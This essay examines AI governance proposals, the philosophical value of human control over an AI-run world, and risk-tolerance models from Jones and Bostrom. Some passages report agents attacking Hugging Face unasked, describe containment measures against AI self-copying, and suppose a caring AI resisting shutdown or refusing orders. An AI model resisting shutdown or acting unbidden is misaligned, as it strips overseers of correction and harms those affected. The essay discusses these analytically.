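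In the scenario, Rodriguez and Cox put economic growth at about 85 percent in 2032–33, after which countries limit themselves to doubling their output once a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. Governments auction permits for computing and robots and use the money to pay a citizens' dividend, according to *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*. The dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose writer contributed to the scenario. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* puts it at about $1 million in 2035, when AI has replaced about 85 percent of labor.

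The larger dividend, $1.6 million a year per person, is hard to reconcile with the growth. Paying it to 340 million people would cost $544 trillion a year, about 18 times present American output. If output grew by 50 percent in 2032 and then doubled in each of the next three years, it would be only 12 times its 2031 level. The writer says the dividend is tied to computing power and all the dollar amounts are adjusted for steep falls in prices, so the $1.6 million probably isn't comparable with a salary today.

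Pethokoukis (2026) argues in *Superintelligence soon* that an absurd premise can discredit a whole scenario, and he thinks this one has such a premise. In Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, he cites the scenario's growth of 50 percent in 2032 and an average of 100 percent through 2037, with employment falling to 12 percent. Accounts of the scenario give different figures, perhaps because they use different years or measures. He accepts that superintelligence could arrive soon, but he thinks that real-world limits rule out such growth and that the public would certainly resist it. He points out that Rhode Island had just regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs.

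He has good reason to doubt the speed. The American economy grew by about 19 percent in 1942 and 17 percent in 1943, when the government was running much of it for the war, and it has not grown nearly as fast since the war. Economists who imagined rapid AI progress still expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year, which would double the economy in 20 years. Neither comparison is decisive, because no past economy had robots that could build more robots. Public resistance is a stronger objection, since voters could block factories and protect jobs even if the technology worked.

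But his conclusion doesn't follow for every part of the plan. Inspecting data centers would be just as useful if the economy grew by 10 percent a year. The dividend would be far smaller, but people would need it less because many more of them would still be working, and they would keep more of their skills and bargaining power. Slower growth would weaken the forecast of abundance much more than the case for a deal.

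People keep control in the scenario mainly because the AI stays at a level they can contain. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists safeguards including independently trained AI systems that watch one another and teams that continually try to break the defenses. Guards control who enters the data centers, and the connections to the outside are too slow for an AI to copy itself out. Competition among many companies is meant to prevent any one of them from gaining too much power. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post doubted this part, because a government that believed in superintelligence might take over the companies.

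If the deal collapsed, countries would also undo its effects by destroying the data centers built since it began, so that a new race would start with no more computing power than the old one. This could work in 2031, but the plan delays superintelligence by a decade and lets people become dependent on AI within a few years. By 2037 those data centers would be doing most of the work and paying for the dividend, and more than nine in ten Americans would have no job. Destroying them would be a withdrawal test on the whole country. A president might not go through with it, and a rival who guessed this would have less reason to keep the deal.

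It also ends with people handing some control to AI. Astral Codex Ten explains that around 2040, once people are very sure that AI shares their values, they would give it the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would still make ordinary policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch. This would prevent some terrible human decisions. But the leaders would keep their role because the AI chose to let them, and people would be living under a kindly master, which is the position Pettit objects to.

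A longer delay has dangers too. Astral Codex Ten says the deal might collapse, as arms control treaties have, and that even good inspectors might miss about 1.5 percent of the chips. A country could secretly use those to develop superintelligence, though the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade. Chips and programs would also improve until someone could train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide.

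Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for much less. He wrote the essay in September because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He wants companies to give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek an agreement that includes authoritarian states. Companies would keep training models. He thinks even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time well.

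The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX supported Amodei. The governments whose cooperation he needed did not support him. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins," and that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold China back. The Global Times had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He is therefore asking for China's cooperation while trying to keep it behind.

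In his November essay, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own trial of a 14-day wait, if it continued throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates come from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's group favors a longer slowdown. If they are roughly right, the delays might be long enough to test a model more thoroughly, but too short to train a radiologist or for most legislatures to set up a public fund.

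### Which proposals fit together

A public fund can't protect people if AI stops unless some of them can take over its work. A fund that owned only AI companies would pay nothing, and even years of savings would be no use if nobody could produce food. But the fund could pay people to keep the necessary skills. Paying 5 million people $60,000 a year each to stay in practice at farming, nursing and running power stations would cost $300 billion a year, or about 1 percent of current American output. They would need to do some of the real work regularly, because people can keep up their qualifications and still lack the practice they need, as the pilots of Air France flight 447 did.

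A slower handover would help with almost everything else. It would give researchers longer to test whether an AI cares about people. It could also keep experienced workers available while a country organized its fallbacks, but only if it slowed the replacement of workers, and neither Plan A nor a 90-day wait does that by much.

A dividend that rises and falls with AI companies' profits makes it harder to slow or stop AI, because any politician who wanted to suspend a dangerous model would be proposing a cut to every voter's income. A fund could reduce this conflict by owning many other assets and by paying out an average of several years' profits, so that a suspension of a few months hardly changed anyone's check. But it could not remove the conflict if nearly all income came from AI.

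People can trust an AI to look after them and also keep a way to shut it down, but only for a time. Developers can train an AI to care about people and keep an off switch in case the training fails. But a mother would not let her baby send her away, and an AI that cared about people as she does about her baby might resist a shutdown it expected to hurt them. The switch would be dangerous to people if the AI was right about the harm, but their only protection if it was wrong. They would have to decide which was more likely before giving an AI powers they could not take back.

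## Whether a long, prosperous life without control is a good life

Suppose people give AI powers they can't take back, and it never lets them down. Everyone is rich and healthy, and nobody has any reason to fear that this will end. Most of the objections considered so far no longer apply, because they concern what might go wrong. But an American might still hesitate to press Klein's button even if China were certain to share its wealth forever, and people could hesitate in the same way about AI.

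### What makes a life go well

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean how good a life is for the person living it. Hedonists think that only pleasure and pain affect well-being. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that, on this view, winning a Nobel Prize improves the winner's life only through its effects on how she feels. Losing control would therefore reduce people's well-being only if it made them less happy. Keynes feared that people with nothing they had to do would suffer a nervous breakdown, but the mood-lifting drugs in Klein's scenario could presumably prevent that.

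Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what she wants. If a woman wants her country to govern itself and AI secretly takes over, her life is worse in that respect even if she never finds out. Her brother, who has never cared who governs, loses nothing.

One difficulty for this theory is that people learn to want what they can get. *Freedom of Choice* (Sen, 1987) describes a disabled man who can't move about freely but is content, because he has resigned himself to it and enjoys small pleasures. A measure of his satisfaction would miss what he lacks. People born a century after AI took over might be content in the same way, because they had never known anything else. An AI could even satisfy people by teaching them to want less, and a desire theorist who counts only the desires they end up with will struggle to explain what is wrong with that.

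According to objective-list theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. The usual candidates include knowledge, friendship, achievement and autonomy. If control over one's life and society is on the list, people who lose it are worse off in that respect, but they could still be better off overall. Suppose control accounts for a share $c$ of the value of each year, and nothing else about the years differs. A life of $L$ years with control is then worth $L$, and a life of $M$ years without it is worth $(1-c)M$. The longer life is better if

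$c < 1 - L/M$

For a life of 150 years instead of 80, the right-hand side is about 0.47. For a life of 90 years, which Olshansky thinks is about the most that curing diseases would bring, it is about 0.11. Someone who thought control was worth a quarter of a good life should accept the trade for Amodei's 150 years but refuse it for Olshansky's 90. Higher incomes would make the trade more attractive, and the chance of getting the same medicines later without giving up control would make it less attractive. Anyone who thinks no number of extra years could make up for losing self-government won't be persuaded by the formula.

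### Nozick's machine and its critics

The American philosopher Robert Nozick devised the best-known argument against hedonism in 1974. In his 1989 version, machines can give people any experience they like, such as writing a great poem, bringing about world peace, or loving someone who loves them back. People connect for life and forget having done so. Friendly beings from another galaxy run the machines, and everyone can connect, so nobody has to stay behind to look after others. Nozick asked readers whether they would connect.

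Most people say they would not plug into Nozick's experience machine. If they would have more pleasure in the machine and still refuse it, they seem to care about something besides pleasure. That doesn't prove hedonism false, because people can care about things that aren't good for them. But Nozick's supporters argue that the best explanation for why so many people want a real life is that a real life is better.

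Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested Nozick's 1974 thought experiment on first-year marketing and philosophy students. Of the 79 who answered, 66 (84 percent) preferred reality. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that about a third of those who refused the machine gave reasons that the scenario had ruled out, such as a worry that it might break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people, which is a good moral reason to refuse but doesn't help determine which life would be better for them.

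People may also refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike change. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's summary, a stranger tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program and asks whether you'd like to be unplugged. If people refuse the machine because they value reality, they should now want to leave it.

De Brigard gave different students different accounts of the life outside. In the version that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, only 3 of 24 chose reality, and the encyclopedia attributes the fall from 84 percent to 13 percent to status quo bias. But De Brigard had told these students that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security jail, so many of them probably just didn't want to go to prison. The other versions are better evidence. Students divided roughly in half both when he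 said nothing about the life outside and when he told them they were really rich artists living in Monaco. Neither group was large, but people who valued reality for its own sake should have found Monaco an easy choice.

Another critic, Basil Smith, pointed out that anyone who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows, while Nozick's readers can imagine keeping their friends in some form. His own experiments suggest that this explains part of De Brigard's result. Someone who stays in the machine for her friends, even simulated ones, isn't simply afraid of change.

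Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking students whether a stranger, Boris, should connect to a machine for good. Boris had already spent half his life in a machine and had most of his best experiences there. In an earlier version, Boris made real decisions inside the machine, and 75 of 124 students (60 percent) thought he should connect. In the later version, he only felt as if he were making them, and 55 percent thought he should connect. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the students may not have cared much whether Boris's choices were real. But each student saw only one version, and they might have cared more if Weijers had asked them to compare the two.

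Other philosophers have changed the question so that pleasure can't affect the answer. They describe two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one in a machine, and ask which is better. In a study by Rowland, more than 90 percent of people said a stranger should choose the real one. But Rowland didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist believes. Even a hedonist might choose the real life if she were only 99 percent sure of hedonism, because she would lose no pleasure and the real life might be better.

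Weijers concludes that his fairest version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still thinks that biases such as attachment to the status quo may explain the refusals, and points to people who have found meaning in online worlds like Second Life. But a bias can explain why people refuse without making them wrong to refuse. Attachment to the status quo may also partly explain why Americans who now govern themselves would hesitate to press Klein's button, and it might lead their great-grandchildren to refuse to take control back from AI.

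### How an AI-run world differs from the machine

In a world run by AI, a woman cured of cancer really is cured, and she can celebrate with real people. Someone who refuses Nozick's experience machine because she wants a real life would not have that reason to refuse life in this world. People there can write poems that others read, but they probably can't bring about world peace, because AI will already have done so.

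Nozick imagined another device, the "result machine", that is closer to this scenario. It produces in the real world whatever results a person would have produced herself, and it deceives nobody. Nozick still found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. If he was right, people can lose something important without losing touch with reality. But the objection is strongest against a machine that does everything, and an AI that cured diseases and ran the power stations would still leave people plenty to do for themselves.

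Some parts of an AI-run world could resemble the experience machine. Nell Watson, an AI ethics expert who contributed to Anderson and Rainie's *Being Human in 2035* (2025), expects AI companions to suit each user's psychological needs so well that they might overshadow human relationships, which take compromise and effort. If AI companions feel nothing, which is disputed, a man whose closest companion was an AI would have much of the experience of friendship without having a friend. Politics could also become a pretense. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them have been deceiving him for their own gain. Voters would be in a similar position if they believed that their elections still decided something when AI had secretly been running their country for years.

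The drugs in Klein's scenario change how people feel and leave the rest of the world unchanged. When Hindriks and Douven replaced Nozick's machine with a pill, the share of people who chose pleasure rose from 29 to 53 percent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the pill raises a different issue, because it only makes people's feelings less appropriate to their situation and doesn't cut them off from reality. The pill is therefore a poorer test of hedonism than the machine, but a better guide to an AI-run world. About half of the participants might accept happiness from a drug, but nobody asked them whether they would also give up control of their society.

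### Well-being and agency

Amartya Sen's distinction between well-being and agency helps explain what a comfortable person might lack. In his 1984 Dewey Lectures, *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, Sen argues that neither can be reduced to the other. Keleher (2014) explains in *Sen and Nussbaum* that agency concerns a person's success in pursuing all the goals she has chosen, including those that do not make her more comfortable. For example, a hunger striker who wins her demands succeeds as an agent even though she damages her health.

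Keleher describes a woman who has a nice house, plenty to eat and good clothes, but isn't allowed to choose what to wear or invite anyone to dinner. Suppose an AI doctor adds 20 healthy years to her life, and her husband uses an AI household manager to take over the few decisions she still makes. Her well-being would probably rise, but she would have less agency than before.

However, handing over decisions doesn't always reduce agency. Keleher can post a letter without choosing which truck or airport it passes through, and her life would be worse if she had to choose. Sen calls this "effective freedom", which a person has when others control things as she would choose, and because she would choose it. In *Capability and Freedom*, Pettit (2001) discusses Sen's example of an unconscious patient who has no control over her care, but whose doctors avoid a treatment because she wouldn't have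 wanted it. An AI could similarly run an economy according to what people would choose.

On this account, people would have effective freedom if the AI kept the peace because they wanted it, but not if it did so because it had decided that peace was good for them, though they would be equally safe. Even in the second case, Sen would count the peace as a kind of success for people who had wanted it. Keleher disagrees, because someone whose goal comes about without her involvement, and for reasons unrelated to her wishes, has achieved nothing as an agent.

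Mathematicians have already experienced some of this. When OpenAI released its hundreds of results, the new Association for Human Mathematics, which has about 1,000 members, said that mathematicians hadn't wanted this work done, according to Klein. Many of them surely wanted answers to the problems, but a mathematician who has spent 20 years on a problem usually wants to solve it herself, or at least help, and she can't once AI has solved it.

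Pettit thinks effective freedom requires two further things. People must be able to get what they want, whatever it is, because otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to like prison. They must also not depend on somebody's goodwill, which is why he objects to the kindly master. An AI that people couldn't remove might give them everything else they asked for and still fail the first requirement, because they couldn't get control back if they came to want it.

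The philosopher G. A. Cohen complained that Sen's emphasis on what people can do overrates activity, as though nobody could live well while others took care of things. Pettit replies that people can leave a system alone and still be in charge, provided that it would change to match their wishes if it stopped suiting them. By that standard, people who spent their lives on the beach while AI ran the economy would lose no freedom as long as they could change the arrangement.

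Sen also counts long life as a kind of freedom. In 1984 South Africa's income per head was more than six times Sri Lanka's, but life expectancy at birth was 54 years in South Africa and 70 in Sri Lanka. Sen concludes that Sri Lankans had more freedom to live long. On his view, the medicines Amodei forecasts would make people freer, so giving up control to get them would mean exchanging some freedoms for others.

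### One's own life and humanity's future

Control over one's own life includes decisions about where to live, whom to marry and how to spend the day. Humanity's control over its future includes decisions about laws, wars and which machines to build. People can have much of one kind of control and little of the other. In the 1980s, residents of Hong Kong could change jobs, start companies and travel abroad, but Britain appointed their governor. An American with three badly paid jobs may vote in every election but rarely have an hour to herself.

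The gains from AI could give people back much of the personal control they lose, and even increase it. A paralyzed man who learned to walk again could go where he liked, and a woman with a secure income could leave a cruel husband. In an AI-run world, most people might run their own lives more freely than they do now. But the gains can only compensate people for the loss of humanity's collective control, not restore it.

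If AI took over the government, citizens would lose their shared ability to remove a bad government, something none of them can do alone. Each person may still seem to need very little compensation. An American voter is one of about 150 million in a presidential election, and her vote almost never decides the result, so she would hardly notice the difference in her own power. But by this reasoning a country could abolish elections without harming anyone, since each citizen would lose almost nothing.

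The two kinds of control are also connected, because people who can't change the rules have only as much personal control as the rules allow. Suppose an AI let people live as they pleased but banned mountain climbing because it was too dangerous. Most people wouldn't mind, but climbers would lose something important to them, with nobody to persuade and no other way to change the rule.

Some populations have had to choose between money and self-government. In September 1958, France offered its African colonies membership of a French-led community or immediate independence without French support. Guinea's leader, Sékou Touré, said his people preferred poverty in freedom to wealth in slavery, and about 95 percent of voters chose independence. France withdrew its officials and its aid. France's other African colonies all voted to join the community, though most became independent within two years.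 These votes are poor evidence of what individuals wanted, because local leaders and French officials heavily influenced them. Guineans gained little control in the end, because Touré became a dictator.

### Purpose when nobody needs your effort

Some people worry more about what they would do all day than about who runs the world. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explores this worry by imagining a "solved world", where technology can do everything people do and society is well governed. People would lose their jobs, and much of what they do in their free time would also become unnecessary, which Bostrom calls deep redundancy. A woman who jogs for her health could take a pill instead, a student could have knowledge put directly into his brain, and even parents might find that a machine was better at raising their children.

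He thinks such lives could still be very good. People could enjoy intense pleasure and beautiful experiences, do things for their own sake, and give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they set out to get a ball into a hole using only clubs. Some purposes would also require human effort by their nature. If a man's sister asks him to knit her a scarf himself, a machine can't do it for him. Traditions and promises could give people many such tasks.

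The Irish philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of work in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks much paid work is bad for people because it is insecure and puts them under their bosses' power. But he worries that automation in the rest of life could separate what people do from what happens in the world and leave them as passive recipients of benefits. He considers whether people could keep up with machines by merging with them, but prefers what he calls a virtual utopia.

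Danaher's virtual utopia includes any activity with low stakes, such as a chess club or a pottery class, not just life in a headset. He gives games a central place, using the philosopher Bernard Suits's definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." Chess players make real choices against real opponents and acquire real skill, unlike people in Nozick's experience machine. But people in Danaher's utopia leave the important problems to AI.

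Chess supports part of Danaher's case, because the game is more popular than ever even though a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But nearly all chess players also have families, jobs or studies in which other people need them. Esther Dyson, a technology investor who also wrote for *Being Human in 2035*, thinks the deepest human motivation is "the need to be needed by other humans." If she is right, a good game won't satisfy people whom nobody needs. The scarf in Bostrom's example might, because the man's sister wants it from him.

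Amodei is less worried about losing purpose than either philosopher. He thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that a task doesn't become meaningless because AI could do it better. Few people are the best at anything, and most don't seem to mind. He enjoys swimming, video games and trying to bike up a mountain faster, though others are much better at all of them. People who want something more ambitious could spend years on a very difficult project. He adds that hunter-gatherers might have thought modern life meaningless because it involves so little hunting.

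The argument that people could still find purpose is persuasive, since they already care a great deal about their children, friends and hobbies without expecting to be the best at what they do. But having a purpose wouldn't give them a say in how AI runs the world. A prisoner of war would still want to be free, even if he loved his fellow prisoners, spent five years learning Greek and found plenty of meaning in his life.

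One of Amodei's own examples illustrates this objection. He compares the values he hopes for with those of the Culture, the rich and tolerant society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction. In *The Player of Games*, a bored master game player from the Culture travels to a cruel empire and beats its emperor at the contest that determines who rules. He gets the kind of challenge that Amodei recommends. However, vastly superior machines called Minds run the Culture. They chose the challenge that gives him a purpose, and the Culture's agents maneuvered him into accepting it, partly through blackmail by a drone.

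In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may not have institutions mature enough to use it. He worries about what people will do with that power, whereas Klein worries that they won't have it.

### What people expect and what they would accept

*Being Human in 2035* reports how technology experts expected AI to change human life. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 2,000 of them, and 301 answered at least one question between December 27, 2024, and February 1, 2025. The sample wasn't random, and people worried about AI may have been more eager to reply, so the results can't represent experts in general or the public.

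The center asked experts how AI "might change the essence of being human" over the next decade, including how people act, what they value and how they see themselves. Half expected changes for better and worse about equally, 23 percent expected mostly changes for the worse, 16 percent expected mostly changes for the better, and 6 percent expected little or no change.

They also predicted how AI would affect 12 human traits by 2035, compared with life before advanced AI tools. More of them expected harm than improvement in nine, including people's sense of agency, identity and purpose, and mental well-being. For the ability and willingness to think deeply about complex ideas, 50 percent expected more negative than positive change and 21 percent expected the reverse. More expected improvement than harm in the other three, which were curiosity and learning, creativity, and decision-making and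 problem-solving. Sen's distinction allows for both better decisions and less agency, since a driver who follows a navigation app may take better routes but have less to do with choosing them.

These experts were predicting how other people would change, and nobody asked whether the benefits would be worth those changes. Pollsters more often ask the public whether they are excited or worried about AI, or whether they want more control over it. The answers don't show whether people would accept the trade, because a person can want more control and still be willing to give it up for 30 more years of life.

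A useful poll would specify what people would give up and what they would get in return. It could ask half its sample whether they would permanently hand their government to a reliable AI in return for five times their income and 30 more healthy years. It could ask the other half to imagine that they already lived that way, and then ask whether they would give up the money and the years to govern themselves again. If most people in both halves chose to keep the arrangement they started with, the poll would have measured little more than attachment to the status quo. If most people in both halves chose self-government, or most in both chose the money and the years, the poll would give much better evidence of how much people value control.

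## How much risk of disaster the gains would justify

Nobody can guarantee that an AI will never fail. Some writers therefore treat powerful AI as a gamble in which people live long, wealthy lives if it goes well and die if it doesn't. They try to work out how large a risk would be worth taking.

### Forty years or 110

Consider a 40-year-old who expects to reach 80 without powerful AI and Amodei's 150 with it. She has 40 years left, or 110 if AI succeeds. If it fails, with probability $p$, she dies at once. Taking the gamble gives her an average of $(1-p) \times 110$ years, which is more than 40 if

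$p < 1 - 40/110 \approx 0.64$

She therefore maximizes her expected years by accepting any risk up to about 64 percent.

Now suppose that even success costs people their control over AI, and that she values a year without control at half an ordinary year. Her 110 years are then worth only 55 ordinary ones, and the condition becomes

$p < 1 - 40/55 \approx 0.27$

The limit falls to 27 percent. If she valued a year without control at less than 36 percent of an ordinary one, she would refuse the gamble even if it carried no risk of disaster.

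Both figures assume that she cares only about her own life, and that a year at age 140 matters as much to her as next year. They also assume that she doesn't mind risk in itself, that failure always means immediate death, and that she knows the odds. Finally, they assume that she has to choose now or never, and that medicine without AI never adds to her 40 years.

Different assumptions can change the answer a great deal. If AI cured diseases without slowing aging, and she lived to Olshansky's 90, the limit would be 20 percent with control, and she should refuse without it. If she kept the hope of 150 but cared 3 percent less about each year than about the year before it, the limit would drop from 64 percent to 27 percent even with full control, because most of the extra years are far away.

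### Jones on income and longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In his first model, people can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by $g$, which he sets at 10 percent, and has a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. For simplicity, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that, if humanity survives, consumption then stays constant forever.

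People should keep running the AI as long as

$v(c) < g/\delta$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about \$250,000 and puts yearly consumption at about \$40,000 per person, so $v$ is about 6. If the AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, the expected loss from another year of use is equivalent to 6 percent of people's consumption and the gain is 10 percent, so they should go ahead. At 2 percent, the loss is 12 percent, and they should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

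As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so at some point they should stop running the AI. Economists use a number, $\gamma$, to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If $\gamma$ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. With a 1 percent risk of extinction each year, people should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich if they survived and give them a one-in-three chance of extinction. If $\gamma$ is 2 and the yearly risk is the same, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a total risk of 4 percent.

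The two answers differ so much because well-being has a ceiling when $\gamma$ is 2. If today's consumption counts as 1, Jones's numbers make well-being

$u(c) = 7 - 1/c$

In Jones's model, the utility of a year of life depends on consumption and on $\gamma$, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses value. If $\gamma$ is 2, a year's utility is 6 today, 6.5 if consumption doubles and 6.9 if it rises tenfold, and it never reaches 7. Even infinite wealth would make each year of life only a sixth better, which isn't worth much risk of losing all of them. If $\gamma$ is 1, there is no ceiling, and enough money can justify almost any risk. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that a large economics literature focuses on values above 1.

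In Jones's second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt the AI, and AI can lengthen life as well as raise income. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and life expectancy stays at 100 or doubles to 200. The table shows the largest risk of extinction that he finds worth taking.

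| $\gamma$ | 10% growth, same lifespan | 10% growth, doubled lifespan | Infinite consumption, same lifespan | Infinite consumption, doubled lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When $\gamma$ is 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7 percent. If AI instead doubled lifespans and left growth at 2 percent, the same formula would justify a risk of about 26 percent. More money can only raise the value of a year from 6 toward 7, but a longer life adds whole years, each worth at least 6. Those extra years also directly offset the years of life lost in a disaster. In these models, whether AI can slow aging therefore matters much more than how rich it could make people, although slower aging is the most speculative part of the forecast.

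People with less money should accept more risk for growth. If $\gamma$ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of her consumption, so she should start running an AI with a 2 percent yearly risk of disaster. The average American should refuse that risk.

### Bostrom on when to launch

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice were to launch immediately or never, launching would increase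 life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

His main question is when to launch, since safety research could lower the risk while people wait. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now, $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, and $r$ the rate at which safety research shrinks the risk. In his basic model, people live longest on average if they launch once the risk has fallen to

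$P^* = \dfrac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$

People should launch at a higher risk when the death rate is high, because more of them die while waiting, and wait for a lower risk when safety research is fast, because each year of waiting then reduces the risk more. If years after the launch are worth only a fraction $q$ of ordinary years, $m_1/q$ replaces $m_1$. The table applies this to Bostrom's case and to the 40-year-old's, assuming that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year.

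| If the launch succeeds | Highest risk worth taking, now or never | Risk at which to launch if people can wait | Length of the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 9 years |
| 110 years | 64% | 12% | 13 years |
| 110 years without control, each worth half | 27% | 5% | 21 years |

The break-even figures are therefore a poor guide to action unless people must choose now or never. If safety research is making steady progress, a person who would rather take a 27 percent risk than give up AI forever should still wait until the risk falls to about 5 percent.

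How long to wait depends on how quickly that research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's 1,400-year case, people who start with a 50 percent risk should wait about four years if research halves the risk every year, because the risk soon becomes small. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, they should launch immediately, because the risk would fall too little before they die to justify waiting.

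Bostrom thinks that safety research will go fastest just after developers have built a superintelligent system, because they can then study it directly. He therefore recommends building one quickly and then pausing before its full release. In one version of the model, where developers need five years to build the system and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best pause is about 16 months. If other medicine had by then cut death rates as far as superintelligence could, the best pause would be more than six years. People who got Amodei's treatments from AI they still controlled would likewise have much less reason to risk building AI they couldn't control.

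The basic model overstates how many people would die during a short wait. It gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which produces the right average lifespan but would mean about 560,000 deaths a day in a world of 8.2 billion people, more than three times the figure Bostrom cites. Actual deaths are concentrated among the old, and most people can wait ten years with little danger. If the risk of disaster starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait in his model is eight months. Using the actual death rate lengthens it to roughly ten years.

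The model also assumes that people want as many expected years of life as possible. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, though the expected number of years is the same either way. In a later version, he makes each additional year worth slightly less than the last, using an estimate from health economics. The same adjustment would lower the 40-year-old's limits from 64 and 27 percent to about 53 and 21 percent.

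A real pause could also go worse than the one in the model, and Bostrom lists many ways it could backfire. For example, less careful developers might take over the work, a temporary ban might become permanent, or chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced explosively once it ended. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### People who are not yet born

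Extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later. Bostrom deliberately leaves these people out, but he argued in earlier work that if they count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it reduces the risk of extinction.

About 62 million people die each year, or 0.76 percent of the population. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, then by a rough count, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance only if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. If we also count the people who would be born over the next thousand years, at about 130 million a year, a reduction of less than a twentieth of a percentage point would be enough.

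Even if nobody is harmed by never being born, as some philosophers would argue, people now alive may care what happens after they die. Jan Kulveit, the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, complained in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the paper leaves out most of what people value besides the length and quality of their own lives. For example, they want their children to be happy, and they don't want the world to end. Another commenter, habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality.

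Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view, which he wouldn't endorse as the whole truth. He thought governments in practice come closer to serving their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. He also argued that people's concern for their children favors delay but their concern for aging parents favors speed, so the two might roughly cancel out. That answers the point about children better than the one about extinction, since people can want humanity to continue without having any particular descendant in mind.

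Jones's model counts future generations, and giving them more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings only infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7 percent to 3 percent (with $\gamma$ at 2). If AI also doubles lifespans, it rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer and lower mortality would make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example, where the number of births stays fixed and the future counts as much as the present, Jones finds that doubling lifespans justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

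These high figures depend on the assumption that without this AI people would never live longer than they do now, which is hard to defend over such a long time. If ordinary medicine or a safer AI doubled lifespans a century later, everyone born after that would gain little from the gamble, because they would have the longer life anyway, and they would never exist if it failed.

### Disputed odds

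Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, consider extinction almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence, while other researchers put the risk at a few percent. Such disagreements can change whether AI is worth using at all. In Jones's first model, if $\gamma$ is 1, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years when the yearly risk is 1 percent, but never to turn it on when the risk is 2 percent.

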